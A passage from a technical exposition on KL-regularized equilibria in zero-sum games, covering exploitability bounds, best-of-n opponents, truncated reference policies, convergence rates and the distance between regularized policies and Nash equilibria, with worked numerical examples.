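The logarithmic bound can't be improved much. In the earlier game with one strong action and m − 1 equivalent alternatives, the alternatives can be merged into a single action with reference probability (m − 1)/m without changing anything else. A two-action game whose strong action has reference probability one in a million can therefore have a shortfall of about 10.5τ, the same as the million-action game, while the bound is 13.8τ.

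### Opponents who pick the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's output, draws n samples from a reference policy, scores them and keeps the best. An attacker could do the same, scoring each sample by its average payoff against the defender's policy. The attacker's gain depends on how far best-of-n selection shifts the attacker's policy from the reference.

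Many papers had given the divergence as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this is only an upper bound. Combined with the KL budget, it means that a best-of-n attacker who draws from their own reference gains at most

τ[ln n − (n − 1)/n].

For τ = 0.05, this is 0.16 with n = 64 samples, 0.30 with a thousand and 0.64 with a million. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.035.

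Here is how the bounds compare at τ = 0.05 for a reference whose rarest action has probability one in a billion, and which gives 1% to the 100 equally good replies above:

| What the bound charges for | Cost in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rarest action | 20.7 | 1.04 |
| One best reply, probability 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.46 |
| Any of the 100 best replies, total mass 1% | 4.6 | 0.23 |
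| Best of 64 samples | 3.2 | 0.16 |

The first three lines limit every possible deviation. The last limits only an attacker who uses that method with that many samples.

Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of n samples is the better output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is. At τ = 0.05 the attacker then gains at most 0.035, whereas the formula gives a bound of 0.16 for n = 64. They also prove that if no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when repeated samples are very unlikely.

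The bound requires the samples to come from the reference. An attacker who samples from the trained policy instead can gain far more, because training has already made good actions more likely. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1, the others have a payoff of 0, and the reference gives the good action a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. At τ = 0.05, the regularized policy raises this to 1%. The best of 64 samples from that policy is the good action 47% of the time, for a gain of about 0.46.

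### How vulnerable one policy is

A defender's vulnerability also includes any amount by which the equilibrium payoff falls below the value v, so bounding it takes another term. With the row player as the defender,

vulnerability = [v − μᵀAν] + [μᵀAν − min over ν′ of μᵀAν′].

The second bracket is the column player's shortfall.

To bound the first bracket, let μᴺ be a Nash strategy for the row player. It earns at least v against any opponent, including ν. It is also a possible deviation from the regularized equilibrium, so it gains at most τKL(μᴺ‖ρ₁) over μ. The equilibrium payoff must therefore be at least v − τKL(μᴺ‖ρ₁). For the second bracket, let b* be a best reply to μ. The column player's shortfall is at most τ ln(1/ρ₂(b*)). Adding the two gives

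vulnerability ≤ τKL(μᴺ‖ρ₁) + τ ln(1/ρ₂(b*)).

If there are several Nash strategies, we can use the one closest to the reference. If there are several best replies, their total reference probability can replace that of b*.

The first term depends on the defender's reference policy. Sound play may require actions that this policy rarely takes, and the penalty discourages the defender from taking them often enough. The second term depends on the opponent's reference policy. At the equilibrium, the defender is adapted to an opponent who is also penalized, and a strong reply that is rare under the opponent's reference may hardly appear. The defender then has little reason to guard against that reply, and an attacker without the penalty can use it freely.

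Even with a better reference policy, the defender is safe only if the opponent's reference policy gives reasonable probability to the replies that would expose the defender's mistakes.

### When the defender's reference is already a Nash strategy

If ρ₁ is a Nash strategy, the first term is zero and the defender's equilibrium payoff is at least the value of the game. The second term remains, and it can reflect a real weakness, as in the matching pennies example, where the column player's reference is the Nash strategy of 50/50 and the row player's reference shows heads 90% of the time. The row player's best reply to the column player's policy is tails, which has probability 0.1 under the row player's reference, so the column player's vulnerability is at most τ ln 10.

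| τ | Column player's actual vulnerability | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 2.303 |
| 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.230 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.023 |

The column player would have no vulnerability if it played the reference policy, so all of its vulnerability comes from playing tails more often than the reference does. At low temperatures, this vulnerability is about 1.1τ, roughly half the bound.

If both references are Nash strategies, neither player can gain by leaving the reference, even without a penalty. The pair of references is therefore the regularized equilibrium at every temperature, and its duality gap is zero. The second term of the bound is still positive in this case, because the bound does not account for the possibility that the opponent's equilibrium policy is already a best response.

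When the players have different temperatures, the row player's bound becomes τ₁KL(μᴺ‖ρ₁) + τ₂ ln(1/ρ₂(b*)). Lowering only one's own temperature therefore shrinks only the first term, and it can increase one's vulnerability. In the same example, if the biased row player stays at τ = 1 while the column player's temperature falls to zero, the column player ends up always showing tails, because the row player still shows heads 77% of the time. The column player's vulnerability rises from 0.174 to its maximum of 0.5.

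Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately use unequal temperatures. In most of the search for their Diplomacy agents, they model every player as having a penalty weight drawn from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but their own agent plays with the lowest. This suits a game in which the other players are human and somewhat predictable. In a zero-sum game, a policy chosen this way would have a small shortfall against the modeled population but could be quite vulnerable to an opponent outside it.

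### Actions the reference leaves out

All of these bounds become infinite when the reference gives zero probability to an action that matters. The problem lies in the equilibria as well as the proofs, because a player never takes such an action at any positive temperature. As τ falls, play therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium of a smaller game that contains only the actions the reference permits.

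One example is rock–paper–scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The row player's reference plays rock and scissors with probability 1/2 each and never plays paper, and the column player's reference is uniform. As τ goes to zero, the row player's policy approaches playing rock 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3 of the time. The column player's policy approaches playing rock 2/3 of the time and paper 1/3 of the time.

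The row player then earns 1/3, or 1/6 below the value of the full game. An opponent who always plays paper earns 5/6, or 1/3 above the value, against the column player's policy. The duality gap therefore tends to 1/2. Most of it comes from the column player, who has the complete reference but has adapted to an opponent who never plays paper.

If the row player's reference instead gave paper a probability of one in a million, the column player's vulnerability would vanish as τ went to zero. But the bound on it would be 13.8τ, which exceeds 1/2, the largest possible vulnerability, when τ is above 0.036. Giving an action a tiny probability may therefore have no more effect than leaving it out until τ is quite low.

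Missing actions are common in practice because people can often only work with samples of large action sets. In no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player board game without messages between players, Bakhtin and colleagues report an average of 26 valid orders per unit. Players give orders to all their units at once, so a player with ten units would have about 10¹⁴ combinations to choose from. Bakhtin and colleagues, like the original piKL paper, therefore compute an equilibrium among up to 30 of each player's most likely actions. Any guarantee about that equilibrium covers only the game restricted to those actions.

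Jacob and colleagues also truncate the reference for tasks in which a language model writes its own answers. They generate candidates by nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely options until their total probability reaches 0.9, and they also limit the options to the 50 most likely. Their game is cooperative, so a duality gap would not mean much there, but the same truncation in a zero-sum game would bring back the problem with paper. Always playing a reply with 1% reference probability gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the full reference, but if the cutoff removes that reply, the player can't use it at all.

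One remedy is to keep searching for good actions outside the candidate set and add any that are found. DORA, an earlier Diplomacy agent that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, used such a procedure, called double oracle, to find actions that its proposal network had missed.

### Reversing the KL divergence

The bounds depend on the reference policy because of the direction of the divergence. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* notes that Monte Carlo tree search, the method it uses for chess and Go, implicitly penalizes KL(ρ‖μ) instead of KL(μ‖ρ). This reversed penalty becomes infinite if the player never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes, but it does not directly penalize actions that the reference never takes.

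The reversed penalty also gives a much simpler bound. At the optimum there is a constant c such that q(a) + τρ(a)/μ(a) = c for every action with positive probability under the reference, and no other action earns more than c. Multiplying by μ(a) and summing over actions shows that the policy earns exactly c − τ. Since no action earns more than c, the shortfall is at most τ, regardless of the reference or the number of actions. If both players use the reversed penalty, the duality gap is at most 2τ.

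The reversed penalty, however, leaves more probability on bad actions as the temperature τ falls. If the payoff range is D, every action keeps a probability of at least τρ(a)/(D + τ), which falls only in proportion to the temperature. With the usual penalty, the odds of a bad action fall exponentially in 1/τ. piKL uses the usual direction because it was easier to analyze and implement, and the paper reports that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in its applications.

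### Infinite action sets

When a player chooses from a continuous space, such as angles or neural network weights, any single action typically has zero probability under the reference policy. The bound based on ln(1/ρ(a*)) is then infinite, even if the reference policy covers the whole space. A bound can instead use the probability of a region of good actions.

Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, prove a bound of this kind for entropy regularization. Their action spaces are bounded and have no edges, like the surface of a sphere, and the reference is uniform with total volume 1. Let K be the payoff range and L the fastest rate at which the payoff can change as a player moves through the space. The duality gap of the regularized equilibrium is at most ε if

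τ ≤ ε / (4 ln[2(2K/ε − 1)(1 − V)/V]),

where V is a lower bound on the volume of a ball of radius ε/(2L).

The proof considers one player at a time and sorts actions by how much worse they are than the best one. Because payoffs change gradually, all actions in a small ball around the best one are nearly as good. The softmax makes each of these actions exponentially more likely than the clearly worse ones. At a low enough temperature, this advantage outweighs the ball's small size, and the average loss falls below the target.

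The last step of the printed proof replaces ε by ε/2 so that the two players' shortfalls add up to ε, but it leaves the radius unchanged when it should be ε/(4L). In d dimensions, this correction adds about d ln 2 to the logarithm, so the form of the result stays the same.

A shorter argument follows from the bound on reference mass. All actions within distance r of the best response earn within Lr of it. If V_r is the smallest reference probability of any ball of radius r, then

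shortfall ≤ Lr + τ ln(1/V_r).

This also covers non-uniform references. Suppose each player chooses a point on a circle of circumference 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1 that change at a rate of at most 2. A ball of radius r has volume 2r, and the best choice of r gives a shortfall of at most τ[1 + ln(1/τ)]. This bound guarantees a duality gap of at most 0.1 at a temperature of about 0.0087, compared with 0.0034 for the theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues with the corrected radius.

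In d dimensions, the volume of a small ball is proportional to rᵈ, so ln(1/V_r) grows in proportion to d. The dimension of the space and the smoothness of the payoffs replace the number of actions in the bound. Smoothness is essential because if the best response were an isolated point surrounded by bad actions, the reference would give it no mass, and the gap could persist at every temperature, as it does when paper is missing.

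These bounds describe the equilibrium, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do not prove that their noisy gradient method converges to it. Lu (2022), in *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, proves exponential convergence at any fixed temperature for an idealized version in which the two players learn at suitably different speeds. If the temperature falls logarithmically with time, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) gives an exponential convergence rate at fixed regularization for zero-sum games with two or more players.

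## How fast exploitability falls in particular games, and how close the policy comes to the Nash set

The general bound, temperature times the logarithm of the number of actions, halves whenever the temperature halves, but how fast the duality gap itself falls depends on the game. If each player has one clearly best action, the gap changes little until the temperature reaches a threshold, then falls exponentially. If the Nash equilibrium is mixed, the gap usually falls in proportion to the temperature. The policies can be far from the Nash set even when the gap is tiny, because a player loses very little by often taking a slightly worse action.

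### One clearly best action

Against a fixed opponent, each action has a fixed average payoff, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Cominetti and San Martín showed in 1994 that adding an entropy-like penalty to a linear program moves the solution by an amount that vanishes exponentially fast as the penalty shrinks. Their result is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how small the penalty has to be for this rate to hold. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) gives the constants.

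For a player with m actions and a uniform reference, let Δ be the payoff gap between the best action and the next best. Weed's theorem then becomes

shortfall ≤ Δ exp(1 + ln m − Δ/τ), provided that τ ≤ Δ/(1 + ln m).

Weed calls this the fast rate and the familiar bound τ ln m the slow rate. The proof obtains the fast rate by feeding the slow one back into itself. Let γ be the total probability of all actions except the best. Each of them loses at least Δ, so the shortfall is at least Δγ. By the comparison behind the general bound, it is also at most τ times the policy's entropy. That entropy is at most h(γ) + γ ln m, where h(γ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. So

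Δγ ≤ τ[h(γ) + γ ln m].

Since h(γ)/γ ≤ 1 + ln(1/γ), dividing by τγ gives γ ≤ exp(1 + ln m − Δ/τ). A slightly longer version of the argument bounds the shortfall by Δ exp(1 + ln m − Δ/τ).

The threshold depends on both Δ and the number of actions, m. The best action is at least e^(Δ/τ) times as likely as any other action, but there are m − 1 others. If they are all equally bad, the best action reaches a probability of one half when e^(Δ/τ) = m − 1, so τ is almost exactly Δ/ln m.

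### A million actions, one of them good

Suppose the row player has a million actions, one with payoff 1 and the rest with payoff 0, and the column player has only one action. The duality gap is then the row player's expected shortfall from the maximum payoff, which equals the probability of not choosing the action with payoff 1.

| τ | Probability of the good action | Duality gap | Weed's bound | General bound |
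|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.978 | does not apply | 1.38 |
| 0.08 | 0.212 | 0.788 | does not apply | 1.11 |
| 0.07 | 0.615 | 0.385 | does not apply | 0.97 |
| 0.06 | 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.55 |

Halving the temperature τ from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the gap by about 475 but only halves the general bound. The bound is reasonably accurate at τ = 0.1 and almost useless at τ = 0.05.

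Weed uses the same example, one good action among equally bad ones, to show that the theorem cannot be improved much without further assumptions. For any ε, if τ is at least Δ/ln(εm), the player loses at least (1 − ε)Δ. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the player loses at least 90% of Δ at every temperature above 0.087Δ. Below Weed's threshold, the loss is at least one ninth of the upper bound.

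The number of actions therefore affects the threshold much more than the rate of decline below it. With Δ = 1, the threshold temperature Δ/ln m is 0.43 for ten actions, 0.072 for a million and 0.0043 for 10¹⁰⁰. Once a player's temperature is below the threshold, a modest further reduction makes the gap very small.

With a reference that isn't uniform, what counts is the reference mass p of the best actions. The softmax form gives

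shortfall ≤ ((1 − p)/p) Δ exp(−Δ/τ)

whenever τ ≤ Δ, because the expression g exp(−g/τ) falls as the loss g rises above τ. The threshold is now about Δ/ln(1/p). If the reference gives the good actions a total probability of 1% instead of one in a million, the gap at τ = 0.1 is 0.0045 instead of 0.978.

### When the runners-up are close behind

Weed calls the payoff gap Δ "quite brittle" because a single almost-optimal action can make it tiny. A corollary avoids this problem by counting every action within some tolerance of the best as good enough. The payoff gap is then the difference between these actions and the rest, and the tolerance is added to the bound on the loss.

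This helps only if there is a sizeable drop in payoff somewhere. If a player has 1,000 actions with payoffs evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the best action leads the next by only 0.001, so Weed's theorem applies only below a temperature of about 0.00013. Yet at τ = 0.01 the player's shortfall is already down to 0.0095, compared with a general bound of 0.069. The shortfall is close to τ over a wide range of temperatures, so it falls linearly but without the factor ln m, because many of the actions the player takes by mistake are nearly as good as the best one.

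The limiting case is a continuum of actions with no payoff gap. Weed credits Philippe Rigollet with observing that the slow rate is tight for an infinite-dimensional version of the problem.

### Why mixed equilibria behave differently

When both players are active, each player's equilibrium policy still solves a penalized linear program against the other's policy, but the other's policy now changes with the temperature τ, and so does Δ. If the only Nash equilibrium is a single pair of actions, each strictly better than every alternative against the other, then Δ approaches a positive number as τ falls, and both shortfalls vanish exponentially.

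At a mixed Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same payoff against the opponent. As the regularized policies approach such an equilibrium, Δ goes to zero and the threshold shrinks with it. The linear-programming theorem therefore does not carry over to these games unchanged.

The earlier matching pennies example, in which the row player's reference shows heads 90% of the time, illustrates this. At τ = 0.1, the row player shows heads with probability 0.521 and the column player with probability 0.394. Tails then earns the row player 0.211 more than heads. Since tails has reference mass 0.1, the threshold Δ/ln(1/p) is 0.092, slightly below the temperature. At τ = 0.01, the advantage of tails shrinks to 0.022 and the threshold to 0.0095, again slightly below the temperature. Lowering the temperature never brings it below the threshold, because the threshold falls too.

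The column player's lean toward tails has to offset the row player's bias toward heads. With reference odds of nine to one, the row player mixes evenly only if tails earns τ ln 9 more than heads. Writing x and y for the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads, the two softmax conditions give, for small τ,

y ≈ 1/2 − (τ/2) ln 9 and x ≈ 1/2 + τ² ln 9.

The column player's error is proportional to the temperature τ, while the row player's is proportional to τ². At τ = 0.1, the column player is 0.106 away from even play and the row player is 0.021 away. The duality gap in this game is the sum of the two errors, 0.127, while the general bound is 0.30.

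It takes a much lower temperature to make this two-action game safe than to do the same for the game with a million actions:

| Target duality gap | Million actions: temperature needed | Million actions: temperature from the general bound | Matching pennies: temperature needed | Matching pennies: temperature from the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.0072 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.00072 | 0.0089 | 0.0033 |
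| 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.000072 | 0.00091 | 0.00033 |

In matching pennies, the temperature given by the general bound is between two and three times lower than necessary for any target. In the million-action game, it is nearly nine times lower than necessary at the first target and more than 600 times lower at the last.

### Which games have a linear gap

The exact shortfall identity settles when the decline is linear. A player's shortfall is τ[max ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)) − KL(μ‖ρ)]. As τ falls, μ approaches some Nash policy μᴺ, so the ratio of the shortfall to the temperature approaches

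max ln(μᴺ(a)/ρ(a)) − KL(μᴺ‖ρ).

This limit compares the largest value of ln(μᴺ(a)/ρ(a)) with its average under the Nash policy. The two are equal only if μᴺ(a)/ρ(a) is the same for every action the Nash policy uses, so the gap falls faster than linearly only when each player's Nash policy is their reference restricted to some set of actions. A policy that always takes one action meets this condition. With a uniform reference, so does a policy that mixes evenly over the actions it uses. Other mixed policies produce a linear gap.

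In matching pennies, the limit is ln 5 − 0.51 = 1.10 for the row player and zero for the column player, whose Nash policy equals the reference. The duality gap at low temperatures is therefore about 1.10τ, compared with a general bound of 3.00τ.

Garrido-Merchán's two-action game provides another check on the prediction. At its Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action 40% of the time. With uniform references, the limit is 0.162 for each player, which predicts a gap of 2 × 0.2 × 0.162 ≈ 0.065 at τ = 0.2. The gap computed from the published equilibrium probabilities at that temperature, 0.418 and 0.387, is 0.062, compared with the general bound of 0.28.

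Much as in the linear program, the probability of an action outside the Nash policy falls exponentially with 1/τ if that action is strictly worse than the ones the Nash policy uses, measured against the opponent's Nash policy. At low temperature, a typical policy therefore almost never plays the bad actions but still plays the good ones in slightly wrong proportions.

Quadratic programs, whose objectives include products of pairs of variables, show a similar division. Karumanchi, Rioux and Goldfeld (2025), in *Approximation Analysis of the Entropic Penalty in Quadratic Programming*, minimize such objectives with an entropy penalty. They prove that the exponential rate still holds for concave problems. They rewrite these problems as linear programs whose costs depend on the penalty, which raises the same difficulty that Δ might shrink to zero, and show that it does not. For convex and indefinite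 problems, they give examples in which the solution moves in proportion to the penalty. A convex objective can have its minimum in the interior of the allowed region. The objective is flat at that point, so a weak penalty shifts the solution by a proportional amount.

When the error is linear in the penalty strength, combining solutions at two strengths can cancel most of it. Liu, Bunea and Niles-Weed (2025), in *Beyond entropic regularization*, do this for linear programs. The entropy penalty's effect isn't linear there, so they replace it with penalties whose effect is. They take twice the solution at half the penalty strength and subtract the solution at full strength.

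At a mixed equilibrium, the error from the entropy penalty is linear in τ, so the same combination should work without replacing the penalty. In the matching pennies example, the probabilities of heads are 0.521 and 0.394 at τ = 0.1, and 0.505 and 0.446 at τ = 0.05. Doubling the second pair and subtracting the first gives 0.489 and 0.497. The duality gap of the new pair is 0.014, compared with 0.127 and 0.060 for the original pairs. However, the subtraction can produce negative probabilities, and the method helps little when the error is exponential.

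### Penalizing only one player

Finding a Nash policy is a linear program, but linear-programming theory fails here because the column player is penalized too. The row player's worst-case payoff, the minimum of μᵀAν over all ν, is piecewise linear. In matching pennies it is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which has a sharp peak at 1/2. A weak penalty on the row player alone can't move the maximum off such a peak. When the column player is also penalized, that player no longer switches abruptly from one best response to another. This rounds off the peak, so the row player's optimum can move.

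Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) prove this observation in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*. They penalize only one player, by a weight times half the sum of that player's squared probabilities. If the weight is below a threshold that depends on the game, the penalized player's equilibrium policy is exactly a Nash policy. In a biased version of rock–paper–scissors with payoffs from −3 to 3, this holds for weights up to 2.5.

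Suppose both players are penalized, and the game has a unique equilibrium in which both use all their actions but neither mixes evenly. Then each player's penalized policy can provably match the Nash policy at no more than one value of the penalty weight. In symmetric games of this kind, such as biased rock–paper–scissors, it never matches.

The argument also works for a KL penalty if the Nash policy uses every action. In matching pennies, moving away from 50/50 lowers the row player's worst-case payoff by one unit per unit of probability. At 50/50, the KL penalty pulls toward heads with strength τ ln 9. So if only the row player is penalized, they show heads exactly half the time at every temperature up to 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. The argument fails for Nash policies that leave some actions unused, because the KL penalty's pull toward an action grows without limit as that action's probability approaches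 zero.

Only the penalized player's policy is safe in this equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, the unpenalized column player shows heads with probability 0.390, slightly worse than the 0.394 when both players are penalized. Abe and colleagues therefore solve the game twice, penalizing a different player each time, and keep the penalized player's policy from each solution.

The threshold can also be extremely low. They examine a 3 × 3 game with payoffs γ, 2γ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact threshold for their penalty is 2 when γ = 0.5 but about 0.058 when γ = 0.01, and it goes to zero with γ. Their algorithm keeps halving the weight until the duality gap is small enough, so the threshold doesn't have to be known in advance.

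### Which equilibrium the policies approach

*Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium (2019)* credits McKelvey and Palfrey with the proof that limits of entropy-regularized equilibria are Nash equilibria. When a zero-sum game has many Nash equilibria, a short argument identifies the limit. Let (μᴺ, νᴺ) be any of them. At the regularized equilibrium (μ, ν), neither player can raise their penalized payoff by switching to their Nash policy. Adding these two conditions gives

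KL(μ‖ρ₁) + KL(ν‖ρ₂) ≤ KL(μᴺ‖ρ₁) + KL(νᴺ‖ρ₂) − [μᴺᵀAν − μᵀAνᴺ]/τ.

The bracket is never negative, because a Nash policy earns at least the value of the game and holds the opponent to at most that value. The regularized equilibrium is therefore at least as close to the references, in total divergence, as any Nash equilibrium. As τ falls, it approaches the Nash equilibrium closest to the references. If the references are uniform, this is the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy.

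*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) finds that in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with infinitely many equilibria, the learned policy approaches the maximum-entropy equilibrium as the weight on a fixed uniform reference falls, but some exploitability remains at any fixed weight. An algorithm that moves its reference during training avoids this trade-off between regularization and exploitability, and ends at 99.7% of the maximum entropy.

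### A small gap can hide a large distance

The duality gap measures payoffs, so choices that hardly affect payoffs hardly change it. Suppose a player has two actions whose payoffs differ by 0.01, and the reference policy is uniform. At τ = 0.1 the player takes the worse action 47.5% of the time. The Nash policy never takes it, but the difference in expected payoff is only about 0.005. At τ = 0.01 the player still takes the worse action 27% of the time, and getting that below 1% requires τ of about 0.002.

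An opponent can gain very little by exploiting the near-even mixture, but the mixture can mislead someone who wants to know what the Nash policy does. They might conclude from the regularized policy at τ = 0.1 that optimal play mixes the two actions about evenly, when it uses only one.

The mixture is also a Nash policy for a slightly different game. Raising the worse action's payoff by 0.01 makes the two actions equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* proves more generally that the set of all pairs of a game and one of its logit equilibria uniformly approximates the set of all pairs of a game and one of its Nash equilibria. This approximation allows the payoffs to change as well as the policies, so it does not guarantee a nearby Nash equilibrium in the original game.

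Similar values are even weaker evidence that the policies are close, although Zeng and colleagues introduce their bound on the change in equilibrium value as a bound on the distance between the equilibria. In the matching pennies example at τ = 0.1, the average payoff is 0.495, only 0.005 from the value of the game, while the duality gap is 0.127.

### Converting a gap into a distance

In any finite zero-sum game, a small enough gap does eventually force the policies close to the Nash set. There is a constant c > 0, which depends on the game, such that every pair of policies satisfies

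distance to the Nash set ≤ duality gap / c.

The duality gap grows at least in proportion to the policy's distance from the Nash set, measured as Euclidean distance between probability vectors. This is again because worst-case payoffs are piecewise linear. Moving away from the Nash set raises the gap at a rate set by the slope of one of the linear pieces, and because there are finitely many pieces, the lowest such rate is positive.

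Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm proved such an inequality for matrix games in 2008. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) independently proved an equivalent result in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*. Their version covers any game whose payoff is linear in each player's policy and whose sets of allowed policies have flat sides, even if the equilibrium is not unique. They also constructed a game with a curved set of policies for which only a weaker relation holds. They later noted that the 2008 proof was simpler and extended to their setting.

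Converting a bound on distance into a bound on the gap is easier. Wei and colleagues point out that the gap is at most a constant times the distance, because a small change in a policy can change payoffs only slightly. The constant depends on the size of the payoffs and the number of actions, but not on near-ties. A guarantee on distance is therefore stronger than a guarantee on the gap.

The constant c is large in some games and tiny in others. For the choice between two actions it is Δ/√2, or 0.007 when their payoffs differ by 0.01. With the shortfall of 0.00475, the inequality gives a maximum distance of 0.67, which is the actual distance. With the general bound of 0.069, it gives 9.8, although no two policies in this game are more than 1.41 apart.

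In *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024) show that c can be arbitrarily small even with three actions per player. Their example is the diagonal game with payoffs γ, 2γ and 1 that Abe and colleagues later used. It can be seen as a game of hide-and-seek in which the row player hides in one of three places and the column player searches one. If they choose the same place, the row player loses γ, 2γ or 1, depending on the place.

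At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose the three places with probabilities proportional to 2, 1 and 2γ. If the row player always hides in the first place and the column player always searches the third, the duality gap is γ, but the column player's policy is about as far from the Nash policy as possible. So c is at most 2γ.

Regularized equilibria in this game can also have a small duality gap while being far from the Nash equilibrium. With γ = 0.01, uniform references and τ = 0.1, the column player searches the third place 35% of the time, compared with 0.7% at the Nash equilibrium, yet the duality gap is only 0.012. The row player almost never hides in the third place, so the column player finds little there, but it would find little elsewhere either.

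| Game | τ | Duality gap | Distance to the Nash set | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good action in a million | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Matching pennies, biased row reference | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.71 |
| Two actions that differ by 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Hide-and-seek with γ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.54 | at most 0.02 |

The constant in this inequality also explains the threshold for penalizing one player. In a matrix game, the theorem of Abe and colleagues guarantees an exact Nash policy whenever the penalty weight is below the penalized player's constant. When worst-case payoff falls steeply away from the Nash set, the steepness keeps low-gap policies close to the set and also keeps a small penalty from moving the policy off it.

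### What makes the constant small

Anagnostides and Sandholm trace c to three features of a game with a unique equilibrium. It can be small if the equilibrium uses some action very rarely, if some unused action is almost as good as those in use, or if the actions in use have such similar payoffs that the equations for the mixing probabilities barely determine those probabilities. Hide-and-seek with a small γ is an example of the first case, because the third place has a tiny equilibrium probability, and the choice between two nearly equal actions is an example of the second.

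They then add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each entry of an arbitrary payoff matrix with entries between −1 and 1. With high probability, the constant in the resulting game is at least some polynomial in σ and 1/(nm), where n and m are the numbers of actions. Small random changes to the payoffs would therefore usually be enough to make an extremely small constant larger.

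This is reassuring mainly for games of moderate size, because the guarantee on distance gets worse as a power of the number of actions, while the general bound on the duality gap grows only with the logarithm of that number. The guarantee also assumes independent noise in every payoff entry, which is a poor model of games with exact copies of an action or many actions that differ only trivially.

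## What training error adds and what a low temperature costs

Training usually stops before the players reach the regularized equilibrium exactly. An opponent can then exploit the remaining training error as well as the bias from the penalty. With uniform references, any pair of policies satisfies

duality gap ≤ regularized gap + τ(ln m + ln n).

For other reference policies, the logarithms become ln(1/ρ₁(a*)) and ln(1/ρ₂(b*)), where a* and b* are best responses to the trained policies. Lowering τ shrinks the second term, but it also weakens the curvature that makes the players converge to a unique equilibrium, so the first term shrinks more slowly during training.

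The amount of training needed to reach a duality gap of ε depends on what the players can observe. They need on the order of 1/ε updates if they know the exact payoff of every action, and 1/ε² samples if they have to estimate payoffs from noisy queries. If each player sees only their own payoffs and the policies themselves have to converge, it can take on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds.

### With exact payoffs

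In the method of Cen and colleagues, each player first predicts the opponent's next policy and then responds to the prediction. The row player's update is

μ_{t+1}(a) ∝ μ_t(a)^(1−ητ) exp(η q̂(a)),

where q̂(a) is the average payoff of action a against the predicted opponent and η is the learning rate. The exponent 1 − ητ gradually erases old preferences, which is the effect of the entropy bonus. If the predictions were perfect, the players could set η = 1/τ. The exponent would then be zero, the update would become the softmax condition, and a single step would reach the equilibrium. Real predictions are reliable only for small steps, so η can be at most 1/(τ + 2M), where M is the largest absolute payoff.

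Cen and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the KL divergence of the regularized equilibrium from the current policies by at most 1 − ητ, where η is the learning rate and τ is the temperature. The error therefore falls exponentially, which optimization papers call linear convergence. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and the largest allowed learning rate, halving the divergence takes at most about 14 updates at τ = 0.1 and 139 at τ = 0.01. If the players have different temperatures, the lower one determines the speed.

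To reach a duality gap of ε in the original game, they make τ proportional to ε. The number of updates is then of order 1/ε, up to logarithms. Their constants give these sufficient numbers:

| Actions per player | Target duality gap | Temperature | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0054 | 3,850 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00054 | 55,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 31,000 |

These are worst cases. In the earlier game with one good action among a million, a temperature of 0.062 gives a gap of 0.1, and the divergence shrinks by 3% per update instead of 0.045%.

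The same trade-off appears when a player faces an arbitrary opponent for T rounds. Regret in the penalized game grows only as (ln T)/τ, but converting it to regret in the original payoffs adds an amount proportional to τT. Choosing τ to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(T ln T).

Methods without a penalty can also reach a gap of order 1/T after T updates, but for the average of all the policies played. Tsuchiya (2026) proves in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that deterministic methods cannot guarantee a faster rate for average policies. The advantage of the penalty is that the final policy converges, even when the game has many Nash equilibria. This matters when neural networks represent the policies because, as Fiegel and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to average such policies.

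The theorem assumes that each player learns the exact average payoff of every action against the opponent's current policy. It also assumes that players store their policies as tables and can set each probability separately. Updating a neural network changes many probabilities at once, so the theorem does not apply to neural network policies. The number of updates barely depends on the number of actions, but each update must go through every action.

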